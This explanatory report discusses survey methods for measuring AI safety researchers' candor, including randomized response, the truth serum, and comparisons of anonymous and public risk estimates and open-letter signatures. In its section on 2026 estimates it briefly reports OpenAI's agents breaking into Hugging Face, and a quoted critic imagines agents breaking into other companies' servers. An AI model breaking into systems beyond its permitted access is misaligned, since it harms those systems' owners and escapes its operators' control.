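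Randomized response did best. Respondents tossed a coin and said "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted for the amendment. Only people who had voted against it and tossed tails were supposed to say "no". About 32 percent of those who answered did, and doubling that share gives an estimate of 63 percent voting against, close to the truth. But some people probably never tossed the coin, since 65 percent of those who answered a question about an earlier practice toss said it had landed heads. Under one assumption about how these people behaved, Rosenfeld and colleagues calculated that the estimate would drop to 55 percent, still much better than the direct question.

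*More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) had less encouraging results. The study recruited about 6,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one game, players privately predicted the roll of a die and received $2 if they said they had been right. Only one in six should have been right by luck, so the number of claimed wins showed that about a quarter of the players had cheated. The survey then asked the players whether they had been honest.

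Only 10 percent of the cheaters confessed when asked directly. The crosswise model raised this to almost 30 percent, but it also classed about 11 percent of the honest players as cheaters. In a second game, where players could see that the software might have recorded their roll, about 5 percent cheated and most of them admitted it when asked directly. The crosswise model overestimated the cheating by about 8 percentage points, and forced response put the share of cheaters slightly below zero, which is impossible unless people ignored the instructions. Höglinger and Jann found that no indirect method did better overall than the direct question across both games.

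Respondents who misunderstand the crosswise model or click at random could explain such errors, because random answers pull its estimate toward 50 percent. If 22 percent of respondents answered at random, the estimate would be 11 percent for something nobody had done. If the true rate were 30 percent, the estimate would rise only to about 34 percent. A crosswise survey asking researchers whether they had ever faked a safety test could therefore indicate that some had, even if none had.

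Wolter and Diekmann (2021), in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, tested the crosswise model for false positives with students in Germany and an online panel in Switzerland. They asked about things that almost nobody there has experienced, such as Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The model gave rates of up to 15 percent. Some of these false positives came from people who rushed through the survey, and some from problems with the harmless questions about birthdays and house numbers.

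In the same surveys, list experiments mostly gave rates near zero, as they should. But Wolter and Diekmann describe a list experiment by other researchers which implied that the prime minister of Singapore had invited 12 percent of respondents to dinner. Kuhn and Vivyan (2022), in *The Misreporting Trade-off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, asked people in two countries whether they had voted. Some lied when asked directly, but mistakes in the list experiments were so common that the direct question had less error overall.

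### When the protection is worth the noise

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions on the same subjects. The bias in direct answers was usually below 10 percentage points, and for questions about prejudice it was close to zero. But people did overstate their support for authoritarian regimes, which can punish critics. An employer has much less power than a dictator, but the example question is more like a question about such a regime than one about prejudice.

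Blair and colleagues argue that fear or embarrassment biases an answer only if the respondent

- has some person or organization in mind,
- thinks they could learn her answer,
- thinks she knows which answer they prefer, and
- expects giving a different one to cost her something.

All four conditions could easily hold for a researcher who has withheld a concern from her employer. A well-designed anonymous survey removes the second condition without adding any noise, so with 120 respondents a direct anonymous question is usually the best choice.

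Warner's method is attractive if the surveyor can reach several hundred people and has reason to think that more than a quarter of those affected would lie. With 400 respondents, its margin of error is about 10 percentage points. AI safety researchers should find the instructions easier than most people do, but the surveyor can check by using the same method to ask whether they have ever had Chagas disease, which almost none of them will have had. Respondents should toss their own coins, because a suspicious researcher would assume that an online coin secretly recorded the result. Höglinger and Jann recorded the rolls of their digital die without telling the players.

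A list experiment is too imprecise for a field this small. The crosswise model needs fewer respondents, but its false positives make it a poor way to measure anything rare.

Results for risk estimates would also be hard to interpret. Suppose 40 percent of researchers say directly that they put the risk of an AI catastrophe above 10 percent, but the estimate from randomized response is 50 percent. Some researchers may have hidden their fears when asked directly, or some may have misread the randomized response instructions.

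### Asking about colleagues

A surveyor can also ask, "How many of your colleagues have withheld a safety concern for fear of their employer?" Respondents don't have to say whether they have done so themselves, but most don't know the answer.

Suppose three people in a team of ten have withheld a concern and each has told one teammate. If everyone reports the cases they know of among their nine colleagues, the team reports three cases out of a possible 90, or about 3 percent, when the true rate is 30 percent. If instead only one person has withheld a concern but the whole team knows, nine out of ten will say yes when a survey asks whether they know of a colleague who has done this.

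The surveyor can correct for this by asking how many other colleagues know about each case and dividing each report by the total number who know. In the first team, the three reports count in full and give three cases among ten people. In the second, nine reports each count as one ninth and add up to one case. Respondents will often guess wrong about who else knows, and the method misses anyone who has told nobody, which may well include people who withheld a concern out of fear.

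### Prelec's truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a psychologist and economist at MIT, proposed in 2004 that surveyors reward people for honest answers even when nobody can check them. His method, the Bayesian truth serum, asks each respondent for her own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give it. An answer then earns

score = log(actual share / predicted share)

The formula uses the natural logarithm, and the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions. If 30 percent say they have withheld a safety concern but the average prediction was 15 percent, everyone who said "yes" scores log(30/15), or 0.69, and everyone who said "no" scores log(70/85), or −0.19. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

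The method relies on people treating their own experience as evidence about others. Suppose researchers who have withheld a concern guess that 30 percent of the field has done so, and the rest guess 11 percent. A researcher who has withheld a concern expects her colleagues to underestimate how common this is, so she expects "yes" to score well. A researcher who hasn't expects 11 percent to say "yes" and the average prediction to be slightly higher, because he thinks those who have withheld concerns will guess too high. He expects "yes" to lose points and "no" to gain a few, so both researchers expect to score best by telling the truth.

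Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy in a large group if everyone else is honest too. The proof doesn't apply if respondents expect others to lie. It also assumes that respondents care about their score, but someone who answers strategically may be willing to give up a few dollars to help produce a more useful headline.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method on nearly 6,000 academic psychologists in the United States, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012). About 2,150 of them (36 percent) answered the anonymous survey, which asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten dubious practices. Every respondent could choose a charity to receive a donation, but one group learned that the donation would be larger if they answered honestly, as judged by Prelec's score.

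| Practice | Admitted in the ordinary group | Admitted in the truth-serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything the study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted from the start | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive increased admissions more for practices that psychologists found harder to defend, as one would expect if it made people more honest. But the study had no record of what anyone had done, so it too relied on the assumption that more admissions meant more truth. Respondents also didn't see how the score worked, so being told that honesty would help a charity may have mattered more than the formula.

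The study's most alarming figure, an estimate that nearly one in ten psychologists had falsified data, is even weaker because it rests mostly on psychologists' suspicions about one another. They guessed how many colleagues had engaged in each practice and how many of those would admit it, and the estimate combined these guesses with the participants' own admissions.

Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz objected in 2016 that some of the questions were ambiguous and that having done something once is different from doing it regularly. When they surveyed German psychologists and accounted for how often people did these things, they got much lower rates. The example question has the same flaw, because a researcher who once kept quiet in a meeting and one who has hidden dangerous test results for a year would both say "yes". A surveyor should ask how often it happened and how serious the concern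 was.

The truth serum's effect would be hard to detect among AI safety researchers. The largest increase in the table is 8 points, and with two groups of 60 researchers, the margin of error on such a difference would be about 16 points.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

The predictions that Prelec's score requires are also useful without the score. Comparing them with the actual answers can reveal pluralistic ignorance, a group's mistaken idea of its own views. This comparison adds no noise to the answers, and few people would be afraid to guess what others believe.

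The best example from a neighboring field is a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked them whether they agreed with 32 controversial statements and what share of their peers would agree. The idea came from surveys of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that a field's received wisdom often reflects "what most people think most people think". The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, about 5 percent of those who qualified.

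| Statement, shortened | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| The field should do more to use insights from other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| Language models trained only on text could understand language | 49% | 51% |

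These gaps probably exaggerate how badly researchers misjudged one another. People who have no idea tend to guess something near 50 percent, which pulls the average prediction toward the middle, and all three of the large errors in the table lean that way. But such guesses don't explain why respondents ranked two of the views in the wrong order. They thought faith in scaling was more common than the view that some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, but only 17 percent had that faith in scaling, while 50 percent held the view about linguistic structure.

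Michael and colleagues found that respondents' confidence in their predictions did not indicate how accurate those predictions were. Respondents who were completely confident had the largest average error, 21 points, though the differences between groups were mostly small.

In the survey, 82 percent of academics agreed that private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58 percent of respondents who worked in industry. The gap could mean that some industry researchers held back criticism, or that people who dislike companies avoid working for them. Either way, more than half of the industry respondents criticized their own sector.

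In early 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, used a similar design to survey about 125 people who try to make AI systems act as intended. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Respondents rated how far they agreed with a statement on each topic, and then how far they thought the alignment community as a whole agreed.

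They predicted some things well. They knew that their colleagues were most excited about testing models for dangerous behavior and about interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and least excited about theoretical work. On other questions they were wrong:

- Most did not expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at most tasks, within five years, but they thought that most of their colleagues did.
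- They thought that the community saw making AI more capable and making it safe as incompatible goals. Most respondents disagreed with that view.
- They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much they valued hard work and getting along with people.
- They were more hopeful than they expected one another to be about making significant progress on alignment before such AI arrives.

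On both timing and progress, respondents thought their colleagues were more alarmed than those colleagues said they were in an anonymous survey. This would happen if people exaggerated their fears in public to fit in. It would also happen if everyone was candid but the most worried people talked and wrote more than the others.

A third explanation is that the survey reached the wrong people. AE Studio recruited almost everyone through a post on LessWrong and offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organization for each eligible respondent. The donations came to $3,720, which implies 93 eligible respondents. The largest share, $1,480, went to AI Safety Camp, a training program that was short of money at the time. One respondent later wrote that they had taken the survey mainly to get the $40 for the camp and weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher.

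That respondent also found in the published data that about 55 percent of those who had published a paper supported pausing or greatly slowing AI development, compared with about 75 percent of those who hadn't. If newcomers were overrepresented, the respondents may have predicted the views of established researchers correctly and still seemed wrong. Berg and colleagues found that stricter rules about whom to include did not change their main results. AE Studio pointed out that about 80 percent of the sample had funding for their work and about 75 percent had done it for more than a year.

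A companion survey by AE Studio put similar questions to about 250 members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use money and careers to do the most good and has supplied many AI safety researchers. They expected one another to rate AI risk and other threats to humanity's survival as the most promising causes, but they rated global health and animal welfare higher. AE Studio noted that the movement's spending fit these predictions better than the members' own views. Members may have judged their peers' opinions by what the largest funders paid for.

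No later survey of AI safety researchers appears to have repeated the design. Any that does should specify whose answers respondents are predicting, as the NLP survey did by defining its population by publications. "The alignment community as a whole" could mean the staff of three companies or everyone who reads LessWrong. It would also help to ask respondents to predict the answers of colleagues at their own employer. If 30 percent of a company's safety staff say they have withheld a concern out of fear, but they expect only 15 percent of their colleagues to say the same, many of them probably underestimate how many colleagues share their experience.

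## Comparing anonymous answers with public estimates

If researchers publicly overstate or understate their risk estimates, comparing those estimates with anonymous surveys should reveal it. People in the field tried this in 2021 but soon had difficulty, because two surveys that both published their results without names had found median estimates of 30 and 10 percent.

### What a fair comparison needs

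A gap between anonymous and public estimates is evidence about candor only if both were given around the same time, in response to the same question, with the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline. Both must also come from the same people, or at least from similar samples of the same population.

Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on the deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives an expert panel's median forecasts for a deadly global catastrophe related to AI. If AI progresses slowly, the median is 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If it progresses rapidly, the median is 1 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100. A journalist could accurately quote the panel's median as 0.08 percent or 10 percent, depending on the deadline and the assumed pace of progress.

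How the outcome is defined matters about as much. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, published several estimates together under his own name. He gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same period.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?", rather than asking for a probability. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the result with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". But a researcher can believe that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction and still name misinformation as her biggest worry, because misinformation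 is already here.

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. Different respondents saw different versions of a question about the probability of extinction, and the wording affected their answers. The median was 5 percent when the question asked about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 10 percent when it asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should have been lower. Naming a mechanism may make the danger easier to imagine.

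### Two surveys, two answers

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent a two-question survey to about 117 people in May 2021. The first question asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of a lack of technical safety research. The answers had a mean of about 30 percent and a median of 20 percent. The second question asked how likely the same outcome was because of AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

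Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published their survey soon afterward, though they had collected the answers in August 2020. They asked for the probability of "an existential catastrophe due to AI (at any point in time)". They defined this as the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential, if humans could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The definition included deliberate misuse of AI and cases where AI only contributed to the catastrophe.

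| | Bensinger, second question | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | About 117 | 135 |
| Replied | 44 | 75 |
| Main groups invited | MIRI, OpenAI, people who had recently left OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, two university centers | MIRI, Open Philanthropy, the same two centers and many smaller policy and research groups |
| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 5 of 27 | 1 of 43 |
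| Answer format | Any probability | A list of 33 options |
| Mean | About 40% | 23% |
| Median | 30% | 10% |

Clarke and his colleagues got much lower numbers than the other survey, even though they asked the broader question and so should have got higher ones. Neither survey published respondents' names, so the difference between public and private answers can't explain the gap.

Differences in how well the surveys protected respondents' identities don't seem to explain it either. One person who took the 2020 survey remembered it as anonymous. Bensinger removed names from his spreadsheet before publishing it, so for at least some respondents his survey was confidential rather than anonymous. He also published each person's answers in a separate row, with their employer if given. If fear of exposure had pushed estimates down, Bensinger's survey should have had the lower figures, because its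 protection was weaker.

### How much MIRI explains

MIRI was known for its pessimism, and the five respondents who declared an affiliation with it gave a mean of 80 percent. Bensinger's results for each group let readers calculate how much these five affected the overall results.

| Group in Bensinger's survey | People | Mean | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 400 |
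| Other named employers | 22 | 27.8% | 612 |
| No employer given | 17 | 44.6% | 758 |
| Everyone | 44 | 40.2% | 1,770 |

Without the five declared MIRI staff, the mean falls to (612 + 758) / 39, or about 35 percent, so they account for 5 of the 17 points between the two surveys' means. The 22 people from other named employers averaged 28 percent, close to the 23 percent that Clarke and his colleagues found. But the median of those 22 was 26 percent, well above the 2020 survey's median of 10 percent. A few very high answers raised the mean in the 2020 survey, so comparing means makes the surveys look more alike than they were.

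Other differences in who was invited may explain some of the remaining gap. Bensinger invited people who research the long-term effects of AI, many of them at AI companies, while Clarke and his colleagues invited many policy groups but no company staff. Including company researchers probably didn't raise Bensinger's result, since OpenAI's staff gave a mean of 21 percent, below most of the others.

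### Scales and surveyors

Bensinger let respondents write in a number, while Clarke and his colleagues had them choose from a list that ran from 0.0001 to 100 percent. Fourteen of the options were below 10 percent and only two were above 90. A respondent who took the middle of the list to be a moderate view would have chosen 20 percent. Bensinger noted that he had to scroll down three pages on his screen to see options as high as 65 percent.

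Such lists can influence people who are unsure of their answer. In a study published in 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. Of those given options mostly below two and a half hours, 16 percent said they watched more than that, compared with 37.5 percent of those given options mostly above it. The effect may be stronger when the question is how likely AI is to end civilization, since people presumably have a better idea of how much television they watch.

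The scale can't be the only reason for low medians, though, since AI Impacts found medians of 5 and 10 percent without that list. Its respondents were mostly ordinary AI researchers rather than specialists in AI risk, so the comparison is imperfect.

Bensinger himself may also have influenced the results. His respondents could easily have known that he considered the risk high, since he had said so in the public argument that led to the survey. Some might have raised their answers to agree with him, and others might have replied because they already agreed. He checked whether MIRI staff were overrepresented and found that they made up about 15 percent of the people he invited and 19 percent of those who named an employer, a small difference in a group of 27. Worried people elsewhere may still have been more willing to answer him.

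Critics have raised a similar objection to AI Impacts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the complaint that asking researchers for a probability of extinction already promotes the idea that extinction is a serious prospect. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader blames much of the criticism on misunderstandings, and admits that a terse description of the 2022 survey may have contributed to them. To settle the matter, a surveyor could randomly split a list of researchers in two and send both halves the same form, with a well-known pessimist as the sender for one half and a well-known skeptic for the other.

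The comments on Bensinger's survey are the best evidence that its wording affected the answers. One person answered 50 percent but added that the answer would be closer to 15 percent on the most plausible narrow reading of the question. Another answered 56 percent and said that the literal wording would make it 38 percent. A third complained that "drastically less than it could have been" might describe a wonderful future that could have been even better, and gave an answer that compromised between that reading and one that meant a disaster. Bensinger thought that losing a tenth of the future's potential value would count as an existential catastrophe, while others in the discussion reserved the term for losing most of it.

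These people changed their answers by 18 and 35 points without changing their beliefs or their audience. Wording plausibly explains much of the gap, but the surveys also differed in their scale, surveyor and invitation list, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. A 20-point difference between anonymous and public estimates may therefore have nothing to do with fear if the estimates come from different questions.

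### The people who left their employer blank

The 17 people who didn't name an employer gave Bensinger estimates averaging about 45 percent, compared with 28 percent for those who named an employer other than MIRI. People with alarming views may have been afraid to say where they worked, but there are other possible explanations.

Some of the 17 may have worked at MIRI. If those who did also averaged 80 percent and everyone else averaged 28, five or six MIRI staff would be enough to produce the higher mean. In that case, 10 or 11 of the 17 MIRI staff Bensinger invited would have replied, compared with about a third of everyone else he invited. MIRI staff may have been more likely to reply because Bensinger was their colleague.

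Bensinger also wrote to people who had recently left OpenAI, and some of them may not have known what to put in the employer box. Others may have skipped it because it was optional, or because they didn't want readers to mistake a personal guess for their organization's position. Nobody listed DeepMind, so either nobody there replied or everyone who did left the box blank.

Chance could also explain the difference. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about 28 points, the margin of error on the difference between groups of 17 and 22 is about 18 points, slightly more than the observed difference. The medians, 35 and 26 percent, are also closer together than the means.

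Even if fear led some of the 17 to withhold their affiliations, they still gave high estimates, so it would not have made their answers less candid. This is a good argument for making the affiliation question optional. It would be more worrying if people had named their employer and changed their estimate, or had never replied, and Bensinger's spreadsheet would not reveal either problem.

### Do public estimates run lower?

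Before he saw the results, Bensinger suspected that researchers who were more worried than average were less likely to publish a number. Years of conversations at several organizations had given him that impression. Fear of looking like a crank or causing a panic could have kept them quiet.

A commenter who kept a database of published estimates compared them with the survey. Nine of the twelve estimates from named people were lower than the survey's results. If each estimate were equally likely to fall above or below those results, at least nine of the twelve would be lower about 7 percent of the time. This is mild support for Bensinger's suspicion, but many of the published estimates answered narrower questions. Toby Ord's estimate of 10 percent, for example, was for the next hundred years, whereas Bensinger set no time limit. In the 2020 survey, limiting the question to the next 50 years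 lowered the median from 10 percent to 5 percent.

The commenter also noticed a problem. If people give higher numbers when readers can't identify them, other anonymous surveys should have found high numbers as well, and three earlier ones had not:

- At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the median estimate that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent.
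- In AI Impacts' first survey of AI researchers, in 2016, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was also 5 percent.
- The third was the survey by Clarke and his colleagues, with its median of 10 percent.

The first two are weak counterexamples. The conference was 13 years old by then, and most of the AI researchers in 2016 had never worked on safety. The 2020 survey is harder to dismiss because it reached several of the same organizations. The commenter thought something about Bensinger's survey had attracted worried people or raised their answers, but could not say what.

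One respondent to the 2020 survey felt odd about answering 65 percent when many colleagues would probably say 10. That was a good guess, since the survey's median estimate for an existential catastrophe was exactly 10 percent. The respondent gave their true figure anyway, so their case is evidence of pressure but not of a distorted answer. Others may have felt the same unease and reported a lower figure than they believed.

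Bensinger's results also undercut his own impression of what people believed in private. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organizations would assign a probability above 10 percent to a risk much like the one in his first question. Of the 19 survey respondents who named one of those organizations and described themselves as safety or strategy researchers, 11 (58 percent) did so. If the true share had been 80 percent, a result that low would have occurred about 2 percent of the time. Opinion may have shifted in four years, or worried people may have talked to him more because he was known to share their worry, making the field seem more frightened than it was.

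### What company staff told Gladstone AI

The US State Department paid Gladstone AI, a small American company, to study the security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone's report, published in March 2024, included estimates that staff at frontier AI companies had given in private. Gladstone had asked them how likely it was that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent.

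These numbers are very high for a single year. A steady risk of 4 percent a year adds up to 34 percent over a decade, and 20 percent a year to 89 percent. By comparison, Evan Hubinger's public estimate of more than 10 percent for the next decade works out at a little over 1 percent a year. Taken at face value, Gladstone's figures suggest that company staff were far more frightened in private than even the bluntest of them were in public more than two years later.

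However, the two questions were different. Hubinger was talking about the death of every human, while "global and irreversible effects" could include much less. For example, thieves could copy a dangerous model and spread it around the world, which nobody could undo even if few people died. The report warned that the estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias. A range also doesn't show how many people answered or whether most of their estimates were near 4% or 20%. People willing to give estimates for a government report on AI dangers may have been more worried than their colleagues, and some may have wanted to influence its recommendations.

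The year passed without such a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence about which estimate was right. Even an estimate of 20 percent implied an 80 percent chance of no catastrophe. A reader who had thought 4 percent and 20 percent equally likely to be right should now consider the lower figure only about 55 percent likely to be right.

Gladstone's estimates are more useful against the claim that the warnings are only marketing. Employees who exaggerated only to impress customers and investors would have had little reason to do so in private with a government contractor, though they might still have hoped for rules that favored their employer. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff gave a median of 26 percent in Bensinger's survey, which did not publish their names. Some company researchers were clearly this worried when they were not speaking publicly, though neither source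 shows that company researchers in general were.

### Public and survey answers in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, far more researchers were willing to speak publicly. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story from September 29, describes videos in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind explain why they are worried and insist that they are not marketing anything. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more and called this "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said no one knew whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or kill everyone. The safety nonprofit Palisade Research collected the videos, so the speakers were people who wanted to give a warning.

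In the same month, Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). He had just joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), so he did not wait until he had left to speak.

In the closest survey of the field, from February 2026, people invited to a summit of leaders in AI safety and related fields answered questions in advance. The organizers published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

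| Who | Event | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 summit attendees, without names | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Nanda | AI leads to human extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
| Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control of AI | "Very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |

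The attendees' median is higher than the two public numbers, as we would expect if researchers soften what they say in public. But disempowerment is more likely than extinction alone, and the attendees' question had a much later deadline than Hubinger's and may have included causes other than AI. The attendees also answered five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nanda and Hubinger gave only lower bounds, so either's actual estimate could be higher than the attendees' median.

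Fear aside, public numbers may also be poor guides to belief because people quote them casually. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticizes people in Silicon Valley for trading such probabilities "a bit like baseball cards", often without seeming to grasp what the numbers mean. Someone who casually says 5 percent in public might give the same number on an anonymous form out of habit.

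In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This policy view can't be converted into a risk estimate, because one researcher may want a slowdown out of fear of extinction and another out of fear for people's jobs.

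Supporting a slowdown was not a risky opinion by then, either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman had quickly agreed. An employee of either company who ticked "slow down" could have been agreeing with the boss. Anonymity would matter more for "stop", so a survey that combines the two answers hides the more interesting one. "Slow" is also vague. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies used pacing to mean "don’t speed up a lot". Using the survey as evidence about candor requires knowing who received it, how many replied, how many chose each option and whether anybody could trace their answers.

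### Asking the same people both ways

No published study appears to have asked the same AI safety researchers for the same risk estimate both anonymously and under their own names. The closest evidence comes from one person, the 2020 respondent who remembered giving lower numbers than usual in two conversations.

A surveyor could run such a study with 40 researchers. She would ask them the same question twice, in the same words and a few weeks apart, once for an estimate she may publish under their names and once for an anonymous answer. Half of them, chosen at random, would answer anonymously first, because people who have just given a public estimate tend to repeat it.

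Keeping the second set of answers anonymous meant that she could not match each person's answer to their first one. She could still compare the two averages, but if individual estimates typically differ from the average by 28 points, the margin of error on the difference between the averages would be about 12 points. If she could match the answers, and they were closely related (a correlation of 0.9), the margin would be about 4 points.

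She could get most of that precision by having respondents do the subtraction themselves. The anonymous form would ask, "How many percentage points higher or lower is your real estimate than the one you gave for publication?" An answer of "10 higher" reveals neither number, so it wouldn't identify anyone. But the question suggests that there is a difference, which may lead some people to report one even if they have none, so she might give half the group this question and the other half the ordinary one.

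People who refuse to be named can't take part in the comparison, and they may be the ones with the most to hide. To include them, the surveyor should ask everyone for an anonymous estimate before mentioning publication, and then ask on the same form whether they would put their name to a number. If those who refuse have a median of 40 percent and those who agree have a median of 15, published estimates make the field look less worried than it is, even though nobody has changed an answer. With the medians reversed, the field would look more worried than it is.

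## What signatures on open letters show

Few AI safety researchers publish a risk estimate, but in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter about the risks of AI progress running out of control. The signers were agreeing to words someone else wrote, though, and the number of people who sign a letter depends on how mild the wording is, who has already signed, what their employers think of it and whether they can sign anonymously.

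A signature is stronger evidence of what the signer thinks when people who hold the letter's view are much more likely to sign than people who don't. Suppose half of a company's staff hold the view. If the chief executive has endorsed the letter, perhaps 15 percent of those who agree with it sign, along with 5 percent of those who don't, who want to please the boss or go along with colleagues. A signer then has a 75 percent chance of holding the view. If the letter attacks the company, perhaps only 1 percent of those who agree dare to sign, along with 0.01 percent of those who don't. A signer then has a 99 percent chance of holding the view.

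A missing signature is weak evidence in both cases. Not signing the endorsed letter lowers the chance that someone holds the view from 50 percent to 47, and not signing the hostile one hardly changes it.

### Pacing the Frontier

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The signers saw a real risk that this would speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter was not a call to stop. People could sign it even if they thought nothing should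 slow down yet.

That mildness won signatures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the organizers for asking only for preparation, avoiding words like "pause" and not spelling out the danger of extinction. He also quoted a harsher review by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called the letter "softpedaling". Soares thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean AI agents that break into other companies' servers, while many signers would mean human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and considered it good politics. But it makes the signatures a poor measure of what the signers believe.

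The signers' own comments are more informative. By the end of launch day 70 of them had added one, and their views ranged widely:

- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly. He signed so that any attempt would be well planned.
- Nate Kratzer of Meta thought that good outcomes were the most likely ones.
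- Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development.
- Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".
- Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe much more likely.

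All six count equally in the total. The last three also show that some employees will sign their names to alarming opinions about their industry, or even their employer.

Jacob Coxon signed an open letter in July while he worked at Anthropic. When he resigned in September, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (as Fortune reported), which nobody could have inferred from his signature.

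Most of the 1,134 launch-day signers did not work full time on AI safety, although about as many people do. They included recruiters, salespeople and a content producer. To learn what safety researchers think from the signatures, a reader would have to pick them out by job title, which many signers did not give.

### When the boss signs too

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it on the day it came out. According to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said in a podcast interview that day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply.

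An Anthropic employee therefore risked little with her employer by signing, and might even have pleased it. Refusing probably did most employees no harm either, since most of their colleagues hadn't signed, so they didn't stand out. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's.

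An executive's missing signature is more conspicuous when their closest colleagues have all signed. A frontier AI company's is too, because there are so few such companies. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported the same week that Anthropic was the only one that had declined to sign a different letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

People who sign late know more about what their employer thinks. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on July 28 and 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about it a day later. The number from OpenAI rose from 330 on launch day to 394, the figure Korbak and colleagues gave in October. At least 64 OpenAI employees therefore signed after they could see that the company approved. The first 330 took more of a risk, although some may have known which executives would sign. If organizers published the date of each signature, readers could tell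 early signers from late ones.

### The Right to Warn letter

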